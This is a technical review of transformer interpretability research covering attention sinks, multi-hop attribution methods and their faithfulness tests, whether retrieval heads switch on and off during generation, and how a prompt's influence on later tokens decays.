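| AttnLRP | Yes | Through its softmax rule | Can be more than zero |
| DeltaTrace | Yes | Yes, between two runs | Zero if the token stays the same |

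### Attribution chained through generated tokens

An answer at the end of a long chain of reasoning depends mostly on the reasoning just before it, so a single attribution step often gives the user's prompt little credit. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B on a variable-tracking task. As the reasoning got longer, the reasoning tokens' share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. These figures come from one example and count all reasoning tokens together, including any full stops or line breaks that acted as sinks.

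A natural response is to trace the credit further back. The first hop goes from the answer to the earlier tokens. The next starts from the reasoning tokens that received credit and attributes them in turn, and so on. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, adds up the credit that reaches the input:

total = w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

Here wₖ is the input's credit in hop k, numbering hops from 0, and ρₖ is the fraction of that hop's credit that goes to reasoning tokens and needs tracing further.

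This makes the sink an absorbing state across tokens, as it is across layers in rollout. Suppose each step sends 0.5 of its credit to the sink, 0.1 to the rest of the prompt and 0.4 to earlier generated tokens, where it is split again in the same proportions. Over many steps, the sink's total approaches 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

| Hops | Sink | Prompt | Still to trace |
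|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Many | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

The sink's total rises between these steps only because the calculation has followed more paths to their end, not because any head has changed. The prompt's total rises by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays at 5 to 1.

The ratio does change if some of the prompt's direct credit goes to generated text instead. If each step sends only 0.02 to the prompt and 0.48 to generated tokens, the totals tend to 0.96 for the sink and 0.04 for the prompt. This might happen in the story about Marguerite, when later sentences take her name from earlier ones. If the path back to the prompt has five hops and each loses half of the credit to the sink, at most 3% of the original credit reaches the prompt by that path, even if the name survived every step intact.

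Whether a real method behaves like this depends on how it scores each step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) allows any single-step method as the starting point, so the chain treats sinks as that method does. FlashTrace scores a token by how much the target vector would shrink without the token's contribution, and it sets negative scores to zero. This rule gives little credit to an empty sink and none to a sink whose contribution points against the target.

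In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use attention weights and emphasize connections that lead toward the answer. This would probably not exclude a sink, since the tokens that produce the answer attend to it too. Dong, Li and colleagues expect noisier graphs in contexts of 16,000 tokens or more.

#### Does following more hops help?

Pan and colleagues tested attributions with RISE, which masks prompt tokens 5% at a time, starting with the highest-scoring ones. After each step, it records the probability the model still gives its original response. The average of these probabilities should be low if the scores identify the tokens that matter.

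The FlashTrace paper says that the first recursive hop significantly improves the attributions, but its comparison on multi-step questions hardly supports this. RISE, for which lower is better, was 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one hop and 0.133 with three. A related measure that also considers the size of the attribution scores improved slightly with one hop, from 0.209 to 0.205, but was back at 0.209 with three. FlashTrace does beat other methods on these questions, but most of its advantage must come from something other than recursion.

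Following more hops helped a great deal in other studies. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text. Their method uses attention weights and value vectors to add up all paths through the generated tokens at once. When they counted only direct connections, RISE worsened from 0.187 to 0.273. *Tokengeist* (2026) also reports that, in conversations with several turns, tracing back turn by turn beats a single pass, including when the model producing the attributions also wrote the replies. Differences in tasks, models and scoring could explain why Pan and colleagues found so little benefit.

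### Dropping the sinks and renormalizing

The usual fix is to delete the sinks' scores and rescale the rest to sum to one. For a single head at a single step, this restores a readable ranking of the content tokens, but it also divides out the gate, as the example below shows for a head in the Marguerite story.

| Generated token | Sink | Name | Other content | Name after rescaling | Other content after rescaling |
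|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The rescaled scores are identical, but if the value vectors the head uses have the same length, it writes only one eighth as much about content at token 500. The repair therefore avoids the false impression that the head has moved on to the sink, but it also hides when the head really has switched off. Reporting the deleted total next to the rescaled scores would preserve this information.

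Rescaling heads before combining them can even make the ranking wrong. Suppose one head gives 0.98 to the sink and 0.02 to "cat", and another gives 0.20 to the sink and 0.80 to "dog". Averaging the heads and then dropping the sink gives "dog" 98% of the remaining credit. Rescaling first gives the two words 50% each, because the head that attends almost entirely to the sink now counts as much as the other. Chained attribution has the same problem when a method rescales at every hop.

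Dropping BOS from every layer in rollout doesn't remove the absorbing state either. The second token can then attend only to itself, so attribution accumulates there instead.

Rescaling signed scores can make them misleadingly large. If BOS has a score of 0.9 and two content tokens have 0.3 and −0.2, the content scores sum to only 0.1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 turns them into 3 and −2, which suggests two strong opposing influences when both are weak.

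*Order-Level Attention Similarity* removes sinks automatically by setting to zero any value more than three standard deviations above the average of its row. This rule would also remove a single word that the model had good reason to focus on.

Arora and colleagues can drop BOS because they only want to group neurons that respond to similar content, which requires just the relative scores of content tokens. But the rescaling removes the gate, which is needed to tell whether a head or pathway has become less active.

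### Faithfulness tests

Most tests of attribution methods measure little of how those methods treat sinks. RISE depends only on the order of the scores, so dropping BOS and rescaling the other scores can't change how a method ranks content. A method that gives BOS 99% of the credit loses only one place in its ranking of tokens compared with a method that gives it none.

The choice of generation step also matters. AttnLRP did well in the test by Lan and colleagues, scoring 0.565 against 0.601 for their own method. They used the best generation step for each question, which can hide steps where the attribution was poor. Pan and colleagues instead averaged over all answer tokens. On their multi-step questions, AttnLRP had the worst RISE of six methods, at 0.286, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace. The long reasoning in that test may also have hurt AttnLRP, so the results don't show which difference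 caused its poor score.

Yuan and colleagues come closer to testing a special treatment of sinks. Before scoring a text token, they subtract the average value vector of the input's text tokens, and they do the same for image tokens. For an empty sink, this leaves a vector that points opposite to that average. If the attention output points roughly in the direction of the average, the sink's score is negative, and the method sets it to zero. Without the subtraction, RISE was slightly worse, at 0.200 instead of 0.187. But the subtraction affects every token, so the sink may account for only some of the difference, or none.

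DeltaTrace had the lowest (best) RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. On competition mathematics it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace and 0.368 for AttnLRP. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that involve looking up several separate items. The methods differ in so many ways that we can't tell from these results how much the treatment of sinks matters.

If a test can mask BOS itself, how it scores the sink depends on whether the softmax redistributes the attention weights. When it does, masking BOS can ruin the model's predictions, so a method scores better for ranking BOS first. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses ablations to learn how far to trust each head's attention weights.

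*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a test that keeps the original attention weights and changes only the content that tokens supply. Removing an empty sink should make almost no difference there, and a high score for BOS would count as a mistake, so a method can pass one test and fail the other.

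## Do attention heads really switch on and off during generation?

Some heads do switch on and off, and the most convincing evidence comes from experiments that removed a head's output or identified what switches it off. The evidence for frequent switching within a single reply is weaker. It mostly concerns retrieval heads, which copy information from the context, and it relies on a score that can fall from 1 to 0 even when the head's attention has hardly changed.

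### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked which heads copy from the context at each step of a reply. They hid the sentence "The magic word is [random string of letters and digits]" in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for the magic word. Researchers call this a needle-in-a-haystack test and the hidden sentence the needle.

At each step, a head scores 1 if the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model generates, and 0 otherwise. Earlier work averaged similar scores over many texts to find a fixed set of "static" retrieval heads. Lin and colleagues call the heads that score 1 at a particular step "dynamic" retrieval heads.

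In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads scored 1 at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Lin and colleagues measured how quickly the set changes by taking two consecutive steps and dividing the number of heads that scored 1 at both by the number that scored 1 at at least one of them. The average overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.51 across the five models.

| Model | Heads that scored 1 at least once | Average per step | Overlap between consecutive steps | Average per step from the top 100 static heads |
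|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 238 of 1,024 | 13.0 | 0.28 | at least 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 149 of 672 | 9.7 | 0.32 | at least 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 415 of 1,152 | 20.2 | 0.37 | at least 18.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 172 of 1,600 | 6.2 | 0.50 | at least 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 176 of 768 | 6.1 | 0.51 | at least 6.1 |

An overlap of 0.28 is less drastic than it sounds, since two sets of 13 heads would still have between five and six heads in common. The size of the set also varies a lot from step to step, which lowers the overlap even when heads stay on. If 6 heads score 1 at one step and 20 at the next, the overlap can't exceed 0.30, even if all 6 are among the 20.

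The last column follows from another of the paper's results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between dynamic and static heads fell from 0.35 to 0.12 when Lin and colleagues enlarged the static set from 20 heads to 100. They conclude that the dynamic heads are not just rotating within a slightly larger fixed pool, but 0.12 is close to the maximum, because 13 heads can have an overlap of at most 0.13 with a set of 100. If both averages cover the same steps, at least 12.4 of the 13 heads came from the static 100. Most of the switching in this model is therefore rotation within about a tenth of its heads. The other heads among the 238 account for at most 5% of the scores of 1.

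### What can turn the score from 1 to 0

If the sink starts to get more attention than the needle token, the score falls to 0, even if the attention has hardly changed, as in Case 1 of the earlier table. Dilution alone can't cause this, but a small change in the query can. The score can also stay at 1 when the attention changes a lot, such as when a head's attention to the needle token falls from 0.90 to 0.10 but no other token gets more than 0.10.

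The score can be 0 for reasons unrelated to the sink. A head may attend to the part of the needle just before or after the token the model is copying. When the reply includes the words "magic word", a head may copy them from the question instead of the needle. The published statistics combine all these cases, so they don't show how often a sink was responsible.

Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the retrieval scores from the model's final hidden state, the vector from which the model computes the next token. The network's F1 score was between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect, so the retrieval scores are not random noise. However, they depend partly on which token the model generates, so the hidden state would predict them to some extent anyway.

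For questions that require combining several facts, Lin and colleagues measured the share of a head's attention that goes to the relevant facts, after leaving out sinks and nearby tokens. This score doesn't depend on how much attention the sink gets. It also varied during replies, so attention moving to and from the sink can't explain all of the variation. But leaving out the sink also removes its effect as an implicit gate, so a head with almost all its attention on the sink can still get a high score.

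#### Signs of stability

Go and Park (*PeekKV*, 2026) found that the important heads stay much the same across most of a reply. They scored each head by its highest attention to any single prompt token, excluding the sink and the most recent tokens. They didn't rescale the remaining weights, so a head's score still falls when its attention moves to the sink. They compared the ranking of heads at a single token with the ranking over the whole reply.

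The average rank correlation was 0.58 at the last token of the prompt and 0.77 at the first generated token. For programming tasks, it was only 0.41 at the first generated token, because replies began with about five tokens of formatting, such as the marker that opens a block of code. It was 0.77 at the first token with content. Go and Park conclude that the active heads change mainly when the model moves from reading to replying and at formatting tokens.

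This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Lin and colleagues. When the sink gets slightly more attention than a needle token, a head's score drops from 1 to 0 under Lin and colleagues' rule, but its rank in Go and Park's measure hardly changes. The correlation could also miss some real switching because it covers all heads. The many heads that are always weak could keep the correlation high even if a few dozen retrieval heads swapped ranks.

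Go and Park also tested their scores by using them to decide how much of the cache each group of heads could keep. With 10% of the cache kept, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.3% on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, when the head scores came from the first content token, and 78.7% when they came from the end of the prompt. This supports the idea that the set of heads that depend on the context really changes, at least between the prompt and the reply.

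The detection method also affects which heads are identified as retrieval heads. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), the sets of heads that two detectors identified in a Qwen model had an overlap of 0.22. That is lower than the 0.37 Lin and colleagues found between consecutive steps in Qwen3-8B, although the tests differ.

### Do heads that score 0 still contribute?

Lin and colleagues tested the heads that scored 1. At each step they ran the model normally, identified those heads and discarded the generated token. Then they disabled the heads and generated the token again. For comparison, they disabled about the same number of static heads or randomly chosen heads.

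Without its dynamic heads, Llama-3.1-8B failed to reproduce the magic word at nearly all text lengths and needle positions. It failed much less often without the static or random heads. This is strong evidence that the heads scoring 1 matter at that step. However, removing the dynamic heads was expected to do somewhat more damage than removing the static ones, because the experimenters chose the dynamic heads separately at each step, knowing which token the model was about to copy.

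The experiment doesn't show whether the heads scoring 0 had stopped contributing, because nobody disabled them as a separate group. The static group probably contained both heads scoring 1 and heads scoring 0, and most of the random heads may never retrieve anything. A direct test would disable only the heads that scored 1 at the previous step and 0 at the current one. If those heads have switched off, the prediction should stay the same.

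Lin and colleagues also disabled increasing numbers of dynamic heads in 5,000-token texts. Accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0 by the time they had disabled 20, even though other heads that had scored 0 began to score 1. Once at least five heads were disabled, these replacements included between 4.5 and 7 of the top 20 static heads at the step where that count was highest. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a head can't retrieve at that step, though the replacements weren't enough to keep the answer correct.

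#### Heads that the copying rule misses

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) shows that heads can matter even if they don't meet the copying rule. In its example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the probability of "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with the tower. The head would score 0 at that step because the attended and generated tokens differ.

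They instead scored a head by how much its output from the needle raises the logit of the correct answer, compared with its output from an equal length of other text. They tested the scores on questions whose answers require understanding the needle, not just copying a matching phrase. To disable a head, they replaced its query with an average one. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely the answers match the correct ones, for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads disabled.

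| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| Copying rule | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the correct answer | 0.000 |

Heads that the copying rule ranks low must therefore contribute substantially to answering these questions. Much of the improvement came from dropping the rule, which requires the attended token to match the output. Without that requirement, attention alone identified more important heads. Including what the heads write in the ranking helped further in this model, but in Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better when 20 or 50 heads were disabled.

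These scores are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether a particular head was still contributing just after its score fell to 0. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) points out that a head can still write an output after the ablation alters its query, so zeroing the output is a stricter test.

Retrieval heads can also pay much less attention to the right passage while still ranking it above most of the context. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on following a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The retrieval heads' attention to the correct connection also fell sharply, but at most steps the connection was still among the 5% that received the most attention. A head that ranks it third would score 0 under a rule that considers only the top token.

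Ye and colleagues then increased all heads' attention to the tokens that the retrieval heads attended to most. This improved results on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms. The retrieval heads' attention evidently still indicated which tokens were useful, although the test doesn't show how much those heads themselves were writing to the residual stream.

### Heads with a real off state

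Guo and colleagues zeroed the output of a Llama-2 head that is active on code and dormant on prose, and found clear harm only on code. The retrieval heads haven't passed such a test. Guo and colleagues define an active head by its large contribution to the residual stream, not by its attention, so zeroing its output is closer to their definition than an attention map would be. But they compared only whole texts, so their result doesn't show whether the head switches on and off during generation.

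To study switching from token to token, researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on artificial text. Three common characters acted as triggers. The character after a trigger was always a copy of the one before it. After any other character, the next one depended only on the current character, so the model could predict it without looking back. The head learned to attend to the previous character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. Zeroing parts of the model showed that the head did the copying and the feed-forward block made the other predictions. This head really does switch on and off within a few tokens, but in a far simpler setting than a language model.

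#### A neuron that closes a head

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identifies a cause of switching in GPT-2 medium, where a neuron in layer 4 controls how much attention a head in layer 5 gives to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). When the experimenters removed the neuron's contribution to that head's input, one token at a time, the head's attention to BOS fell and its output vector became longer.

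The head's output changes length because BOS contributes so little to it. In this model's median head, the projected value vector for BOS is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. The experiment shows that an active neuron can partly switch off a head at a single token, so that the head actually writes less. It doesn't measure the effect on the model's predictions, so it can't show that the head has become unimportant.

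#### Induction heads that leave the sink

Induction heads can shift their attention from the sink to content within a single text. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, studied them in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. On ordinary text, three of GPT-2's induction heads gave BOS between 79% and 97% of their attention. Li also gave the models a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact copy of it. During the first pass, the heads kept attending to BOS. During the copy, induction heads put 84% to 93% of their attention on the token that had followed the current token in the first pass, a share Li calls the stripe mass.

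The change in attention probably means that these heads contribute to the copying, because the second half of such a text can be predicted only by copying from the first. But Li measured only attention, and didn't test whether removing these heads does more harm during the copy than before it. Li also found that no summary of a single head's attention or weights could predict which heads matter under ablation. That result compares different heads, not the same head in two states, but it is a reason not to infer a head's importance from its attention pattern.

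Li also removed most of the sink in Llama-3-8B by holding three unusually large entries of the residual stream at a fixed value, which reduced the average attention to BOS from 0.675 to 0.049. The heads didn't start doing their usual work. Attention to the previous token stayed at about 0.04, and the attention that BOS had lost spread thinly over many tokens. This suggests that a head needs a matching target to become active, and that removing the sink doesn't supply one. The model's predictions became much worse, but not all of this damage can be attributed to the missing sink, because the same intervention also did great damage in GPT-2, where the sink stayed in place.

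#### Why an off state can require a sink

Ran-Milo's proof concerns a task much like the one Guo and colleagues used. The model must output zero at every position except one trigger token, where it must output the average of all the tokens since BOS, including the trigger itself. The proof shows that a single softmax layer can do this accurately only by giving BOS nearly all the attention at every position except the trigger.

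To see why, suppose the model's output may be off by at most 0.01, and the second token, z, has length 1 and isn't the trigger. BOS can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector can be at most 0.01 long. If z then puts 0.1 of its attention on itself, its value vector can be at most about 0.19 long, or the output at that position would be too far from zero. But if the third token is the trigger, the model must output half of z there, a vector of length 0.5. Even with all of the attention on z, the output can't be longer than 0.19. So z must put much less attention on itself, which leaves nearly all of its attention on BOS.

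A model can solve the task without a sink if it uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one. The model can then give every token a weight of zero when there is nothing to output. Ran-Milo confirmed both results by training small models on 16-token sequences. The softmax models put nearly all of their attention on BOS when there was nothing to output, while the ReLU models put almost none there.

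The theorem shows that a head doing this task needs a sink in order to switch off. It doesn't show that any head attending to a sink is off. A head attending to a sink with a long value vector would be a counterexample. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer attends almost entirely to BOS at some position other than the trigger, so individual heads may have no sink. Ran-Milo found one such head in a trained model with four layers.

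### Heads that change task

A head that stops doing one task may have started another. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built a tool for examining what a head does across many kinds of text, and used it to find a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated behaviors. Earlier work had found that this head helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, which the model splits into tokens like "1" and "776".

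The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviors, so the behaviors differ in more than the words the head attends to. A researcher who tracked only line breaks would conclude that the head kept switching off between them, although it was often active on words and years. A retrieval head whose score falls to 0 could also be active in other ways, since the score measures only copying from the needle.

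But a head that behaves differently on different text may still be doing a single task. Luger and colleagues also studied a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. On other text, it seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what it will write next. Their best guess is that both are the same general behavior, but they aren't fully convinced because they looked at only a handful of examples.

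A third head shows how easily a token with useful information could be mistaken for a sink. The head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 test sentences, it gave a foreign city more attention than any city in the country that the sentence named. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it gave 0.87 of its attention at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the position of "a", but an article with that much attention looks like a sink. When the experimenters replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08.

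Luger and colleagues didn't disable any of these heads, so the cases don't show how much each behavior affects the model's predictions. They also examined one pair of tokens at a time, which leaves out how tokens compete for attention, so it is unclear how these heads divide their attention between their tasks and a sink.

### Attention and intervention

The last column of this table asks whether the evidence includes a test of the head when it is supposedly off.

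| Finding | Type of evidence | Tested when off? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval heads change at each token (Lin and colleagues) | Attention and output matching, with ablation of heads scoring 1 | No |
| Important heads are stable across content tokens (Go and Park) | Attention, with an indirect test through cache size | No |
| A Llama-2 head is active on code and dormant on prose (Guo and colleagues) | Attention and ablation | Yes, on whole texts |
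| A GPT-2 neuron closes a head (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*) | Removal of the neuron's input to the head | Yes, but only attention and output length |
| Induction heads leave the sink when text repeats (Li) | Attention | No |
| Softmax needs a sink to switch off in a trigger task (Ran-Milo) | Proof and small trained models | Yes, the task requires a zero output |
| One head has several behaviors (Luger and colleagues) | Attention, head outputs and changes to the input | No |

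Only the Llama-2 experiment removed a head's output in both states and measured the effect on a large model's predictions. A similar test of retrieval heads one step before and one step after their scores fall to 0 would show whether they also switch off within a reply.

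## Does falling attention to the prompt mean the model has stopped using it?

Falling attention to the prompt doesn't show that a model has stopped using it, because attention and influence can fall at very different rates. The prompt's share of attention shrinks as the text gets longer even if nothing else changes, and text the model has already written can carry information from the prompt. But the prompt's direct influence does fade in the models researchers have tested.

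### Studies that treat attention as use

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose an index that warns during generation that a reply is getting worse. At each generated token it adds three penalties:

fatigue index = 0.40 × (1 − attention to the prompt) + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

The attention is an average over the heads of the last layer and covers a fixed number of tokens at the start of the prompt. The entropy penalty rises when the next-token probabilities are unusually concentrated or unusually spread out. The drift penalty grows with the distance between the current hidden state and the one at the end of the prompt. Marwah and colleagues give the largest weight to a fall in attention, which they read as a sign that the model is using its instructions less.

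Marwah and colleagues' own test gives little support for that reading. They used the index to identify the most repetitive quarter of replies from OPT-2.7B, and measured its success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen reply from that quarter scores higher than a randomly chosen reply from the rest. The whole index scored 0.976, entropy alone 0.954 and drift alone 0.929. Attention alone scored 0.307, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so attention to the prompt tended to be higher in the most repetitive replies. The researchers defend attention's weight in the index by saying that attention reflects instruction following more than repetition, but they didn't test whether it predicts failures to follow instructions.

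Marwah and colleagues also used neutral filler to lengthen the input. With 1,446 tokens of input, attention to the start of the prompt was close to zero from the first generated token. A long generation can't explain the low share at that point, because the model hadn't written anything yet. The replies were at most 120 tokens long, and Marwah and colleagues describe the index as correlational.

Similar claims exist for models that read images. In *IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), eight such models described 500 photographs. From the first twentieth of a description to the last, average attention to the image fell by 53% to 80% in seven of the models and by 26% in the eighth, which represents an image with only 32 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing number of text tokens and conclude that it weakens the model's grounding in the image.

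As evidence, they report that invented objects appeared later in a description than real ones, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of its length, and that the models paid 0.1% to 9.7% less attention to the image when naming them. That gap is small compared with the overall fall, and attention to the image would be lower for later mentions anyway. To counter the fall, they merge groups of text tokens in a copy of the cache, which raises the image's share of attention, and combine the resulting predictions with the ordinary ones. The models then invented fewer objects. But merging also blurs the earlier text, so the improvement could come partly from the models relying less on what they have already written.

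#### Instruction drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, studied chatbots that gradually stop following their system prompt, the text that sets a chatbot's behavior before a conversation starts. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts. In each round they asked one copy a test question and used a program to check whether the answer followed its system prompt, for instance whether it was still in French. Adherence fell significantly within eight rounds.

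To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked how much attention one head of LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. It stayed almost constant within each reply and dropped sharply between replies. In a head that attends evenly to all tokens, dilution would instead lower attention within a reply. With a 20-token system prompt and a 10-token question, the prompt's share would fall from 0.67 to 0.09 over a 200-token reply. A strong sink, which slows dilution, could explain the steady attention within replies but not the drops between them. They suggest that the other speaker's messages bring in new kinds of content, while a model's own text stays close to what was already there, and they support this with a proof for a simplified transformer.

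They say that their observations show only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also tried replacing the system prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20. This improved adherence but somewhat reduced accuracy on MMLU, so attention to the system prompt affects behavior. But extra attention could strengthen an instruction no matter what had weakened it, so the result doesn't prove that the decline in attention caused the drift.

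### Correcting for length

Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, try to detect statements in a model's reply that conflict with a passage supplied with the question. The simplest version of their detector adds up each head's attention to the passage and gives the sums to a classifier. They warn that these sums fall as the reply gets longer, simply because there are more tokens to attend to, so they also give the classifier the length of the passage divided by the total length of the input at that step.

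Suppose the passage has 400 tokens and the question has 100. The passage makes up 80% of the context when the reply starts and 40% after 500 generated tokens. If a head's attention to the passage falls from 0.20 to 0.10 over the same period, both have halved, so the longer context can account for the drop, and it isn't evidence that the head has stopped using the passage. A fall from 0.20 to 0.02 would need another explanation.

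This comparison works for a head that spreads its attention fairly evenly, but it overcorrects for a head with a strong sink. In the earlier example with a sink logit of 12, going from 1,000 to 10,000 other tokens lowers the source's share by less than a tenth, while the share expected from length alone falls by about 90%. If that head's attention to the source dropped by half over the same increase in length, the comparison would wrongly suggest that it had risen fivefold.

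Attention to the passage contains some information about whether a reply is faithful to it. For Llama-2-7B, the version of the detector that uses simple sums had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 on its test sets, which is better than guessing but too low to tell from attention alone whether a particular sentence relies on the passage.

### Comparing two prompts directly

A more direct way to measure the prompt's influence is to change the prompt and see what changes inside the model. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran models on two different prompts followed by exactly the same text. (The title refers to black holes, which keep almost no trace of the matter that formed them.) The prompt offset is the difference between the two runs at the same point in the shared text:

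prompt offset = residual stream after prompt B and t shared tokens − residual stream after prompt A and the same t tokens

Because the two runs share all the text after the prompt, any difference must come from the prompt.

Xiang used four kinds of prompt pairs, 100 of each: sentences that differ in one word, paraphrases, English sentences and their French translations, and unrelated sentences. Eight Wikipedia passages followed each pair. Averaging the offset over the passages leaves the part that doesn't depend on the text that follows. Xiang then fitted a power law in which this part shrinks in proportion to 1/tᵅ.

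The exponent α measures how fast the prompt's effect fades as the text grows. If α is 1, doubling the length of the text halves the offset. The prompt's share of attention shrinks at the same rate in a long text when a head attends evenly. When the text becomes 64 times as long, 1.6% of the offset remains if α is 1, 8% if α is 0.6, and 23% if α is 0.35.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last measured layer | Last measured layer, untrained |
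|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.55 | – |

In the deeper layers of trained models, α is about 0.55 to 0.7. The prompt's influence therefore fades substantially over a thousand tokens, but more slowly than it would if attention were spread evenly. Training makes this influence fade faster in the deeper layers, which is surprising if we expect a trained model to have learned to use its context.

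The rate at which the offset fades hardly depends on how different the prompts are. In layer 11 of Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. A larger difference between prompts produces a larger initial offset, but the offset doesn't last proportionally longer. For paraphrases, the offset faded somewhat more slowly, with an α of 0.59.

These exponents slightly exaggerate the forgetting because averaging over passages cancels any part of the offset that points in different directions after different texts. Without that cancellation, the exponents in layers 6 to 11 of Pythia-160m were 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67. When Xiang put the sentences of the shared text in random order, the last measured layer of Pythia-1b forgot more slowly, perhaps because coherent text gives the model more relevant material to attend to instead of the prompt. In the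 trained Qwen models, the decay also slowed in most layers toward 2,048 tokens, so the fitted curves may not hold for much longer texts. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the offset was so close to the sampling noise that Xiang doesn't interpret the result.

Xiang also proves that, because logits are bounded, the offset in a broad class of transformers must eventually shrink about as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. If the largest and smallest logits for a query differ by Δ, the prompt's share of attention can't exceed the prompt's length times exp(Δ), divided by the number of visible tokens. But in the lower layers of trained Pythia-160m, Δ is typically about 17, which makes exp(Δ) more than 20 million. The limit is therefore above 1 for any text the model can read, so it doesn't restrict the prompt's share. The theorem neither implies nor contradicts the exponents measured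 in the table.

### The direct path and the relay

Information from the prompt can reach a later position directly, when a head attends to a prompt token and copies from it, or by relay, when a head attends to a later token that absorbed the information in an earlier layer. Xiang separated the two routes by splitting each head's output into the part from prompt tokens and the part from the shared text, then taking the difference between the runs. The first layer has almost no relay because the shared tokens enter it with identical vectors in both runs.

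The table shows results for layer 11 of Pythia-160m. The last column gives the relay's contribution to the squared offset near the end of the text.

| Stage of training | α, direct path | α, relay | α, both together | Relay's part of the late offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 97% |
| About 1 billion tokens | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 88% |
| Fully trained | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 53% |

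In the untrained model, the relay hardly fades, so it accounts for nearly the whole offset late in the text. Early in training, the relay starts to lose information, and forgetting speeds up.

In the fully trained model, the sum of the two parts fades faster than either part alone because they partly cancel. Suppose the direct path first contributes 1.0 and the relay −0.4, and later they contribute 0.4 and −0.3. The direct part has kept 40% of its size and the relay 75%, but their sum has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1, which is 17% of its original size. Some of the cancellation comes from how the parts are counted, since attention that leaves the prompt has to land on the shared text. Xiang therefore considers only the sum reliable in trained models, and the 53% doesn't mean that half of the prompt's influence comes through the relay.

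#### Where attention goes wrong

Attention to the prompt predicted α only briefly in training, at around one to two billion tokens. Before that, it didn't capture the relay. Afterwards, the first token and the delimiters inside the prompt dominated the attention weights, although they contained almost nothing specific to that prompt. Weighting attention by the value vectors didn't solve the problem, because the weighted length also includes what a token would supply after any other prompt, while the offset includes only what differs between the two prompts.

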